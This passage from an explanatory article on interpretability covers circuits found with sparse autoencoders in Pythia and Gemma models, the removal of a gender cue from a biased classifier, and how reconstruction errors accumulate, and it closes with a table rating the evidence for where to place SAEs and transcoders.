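$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with everything set to its average. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of the behaviour from layer 2 onwards, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

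One circuit deals with phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" and not "managers". Latents in the embedding and early MLPs detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Other latents detect the start of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where later latents promote the matching verb form. Residual-stream dictionaries alone wouldn't show which MLP or attention layer wrote this information.

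The attention dictionaries also help explain how the model continues numbered lists. In one circuit, an attention latent responds when "A" appears again after "A3" and copies information from the "3". Another latent uses this information to predict "4".

Marks and colleagues also used circuits to fix a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so it learned to rely largely on gender. They found the 67 latents that mattered most to the classifier and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after further training on the original biased data. Removing 55 neurons, chosen with the help of the balanced data, raised accuracy only to 75.5%.

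This is one of the better demonstrations that an SAE can be useful, because the method needed no labelled examples of, say, female professors. But the researchers didn't test which sites were necessary.

### What happens to the reconstruction errors?

When SAEs are inserted at many layers at once, their errors can accumulate. Each reconstruction is slightly wrong, so the next layer computes from an inaccurate input, and its SAE then adds more error. If each residual-stream SAE missed 5% of the variance, and the errors were independent and nothing removed them, they would add up to 30% of the variance after six layers and 130% after 26. Real errors may overlap or partly cancel, but later SAEs also receive inputs unlike those they trained on, which could make their reconstructions worse.

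Replacing several layers of Gemma 2 9B in turn with ordinary SAEs raised the loss roughly 20 to 30 times as much in Poduval and colleagues' experiments as replacing one middle layer did in Delisle and Tan's. The ratio is only a rough guide because the SAEs also differ in other ways.

Marks and colleagues avoid the build-up by keeping the error as part of the model:

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$$

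The error $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct on that token. Adding it back gives the next layer its original input, so inserting the SAEs changes nothing until someone edits a latent. Each error is also a node in the circuit, and its estimated effect shows how much of the behaviour the latents fail to explain. Jørgensen and Hansen also add the error back when they steer.

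The drawback is that an error term is a whole vector with no interpretation, and it can contain a great deal of information. The SAEs for Pythia-70M left between 1% and 15% of the variance unexplained. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors from their circuits, performance collapsed, while removing the MLP and attention errors did less harm. The sites rank in the same order as in the Gemma models.

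*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the method to a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, but only on the residual stream, with one SAE for each of the 26 layers and the errors again added back. Of the SAEs' 425,984 latents, about 10,700 to 31,100 differ between the two prompts in each example and so could be part of a circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) questions whether dictionaries are needed, arguing that circuits made of neurons can be small too. If they can, the comparison with 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M may not hold for other models or methods.

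### What do the makers of the suites recommend?

For steering, or for finding features connected to a behaviour, the Gemma Scope 2 team suggests residual-stream SAEs at the four layers with the wider range of settings. They think 262,000 latents and an L0 between about 30 and 60 should suit most people. For tracing circuits, they recommend transcoders with skip connections at every layer, reduced to 16,000 latents per layer if the analysis needs too much compute with larger dictionaries.

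Some measurements support the advice on circuits. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections lowered the reconstruction error of transcoders. On one prompt with the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, graphs built with skip connections also accounted for the same share of the influence on the output with fewer latents. Graphs built with cross-layer transcoders used even fewer, but these transcoders are available only for the two smallest models and may leave out intermediate steps. The advice on steering seems to reflect experience and convenience, since no published comparison shows that those four depths, or the residual stream, work best.

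The table separates choices that rest on a measured advantage from those that are mainly custom.

| Use | Site | Depth | Custom or measured? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards a concept | Residual stream | About 40% to 75% of the way through | Site is custom, depth partly measured | Weak: two layers per model, and SAE results that change order between tests |
| Choosing latents to steer with | Residual stream | High output scores are commonest in the last third | Measured | Moderate: two Gemma 2 models, with a partly circular test |
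| Detecting a known concept | Raw residual stream, with a probe and no SAE | Little difference between the layers tested | Measured | Fairly strong that probes match or beat SAEs, weak on depth |
| Searching for unknown features | One wide SAE on the residual stream | Middle layers, or a few spaced depths | Custom | Weak: no comparison of sites for this use |
| Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier | Attention, MLP and residual stream | Every layer | Advantage over neurons is measured, choice of sites is custom | Moderate: a large effect, but in one small model |
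| Tracing a circuit | MLP transcoders, or SAEs at all three sites with error terms | Every layer | Partly measured | Moderate: good results in small models, but no test of leaving sites out |
| Finding which heads write a feature | Concatenated head outputs, before $W_O$ | The layer that contains the heads | Follows from the algebra | Strong that the split is possible, weaker that it singles out a few heads |
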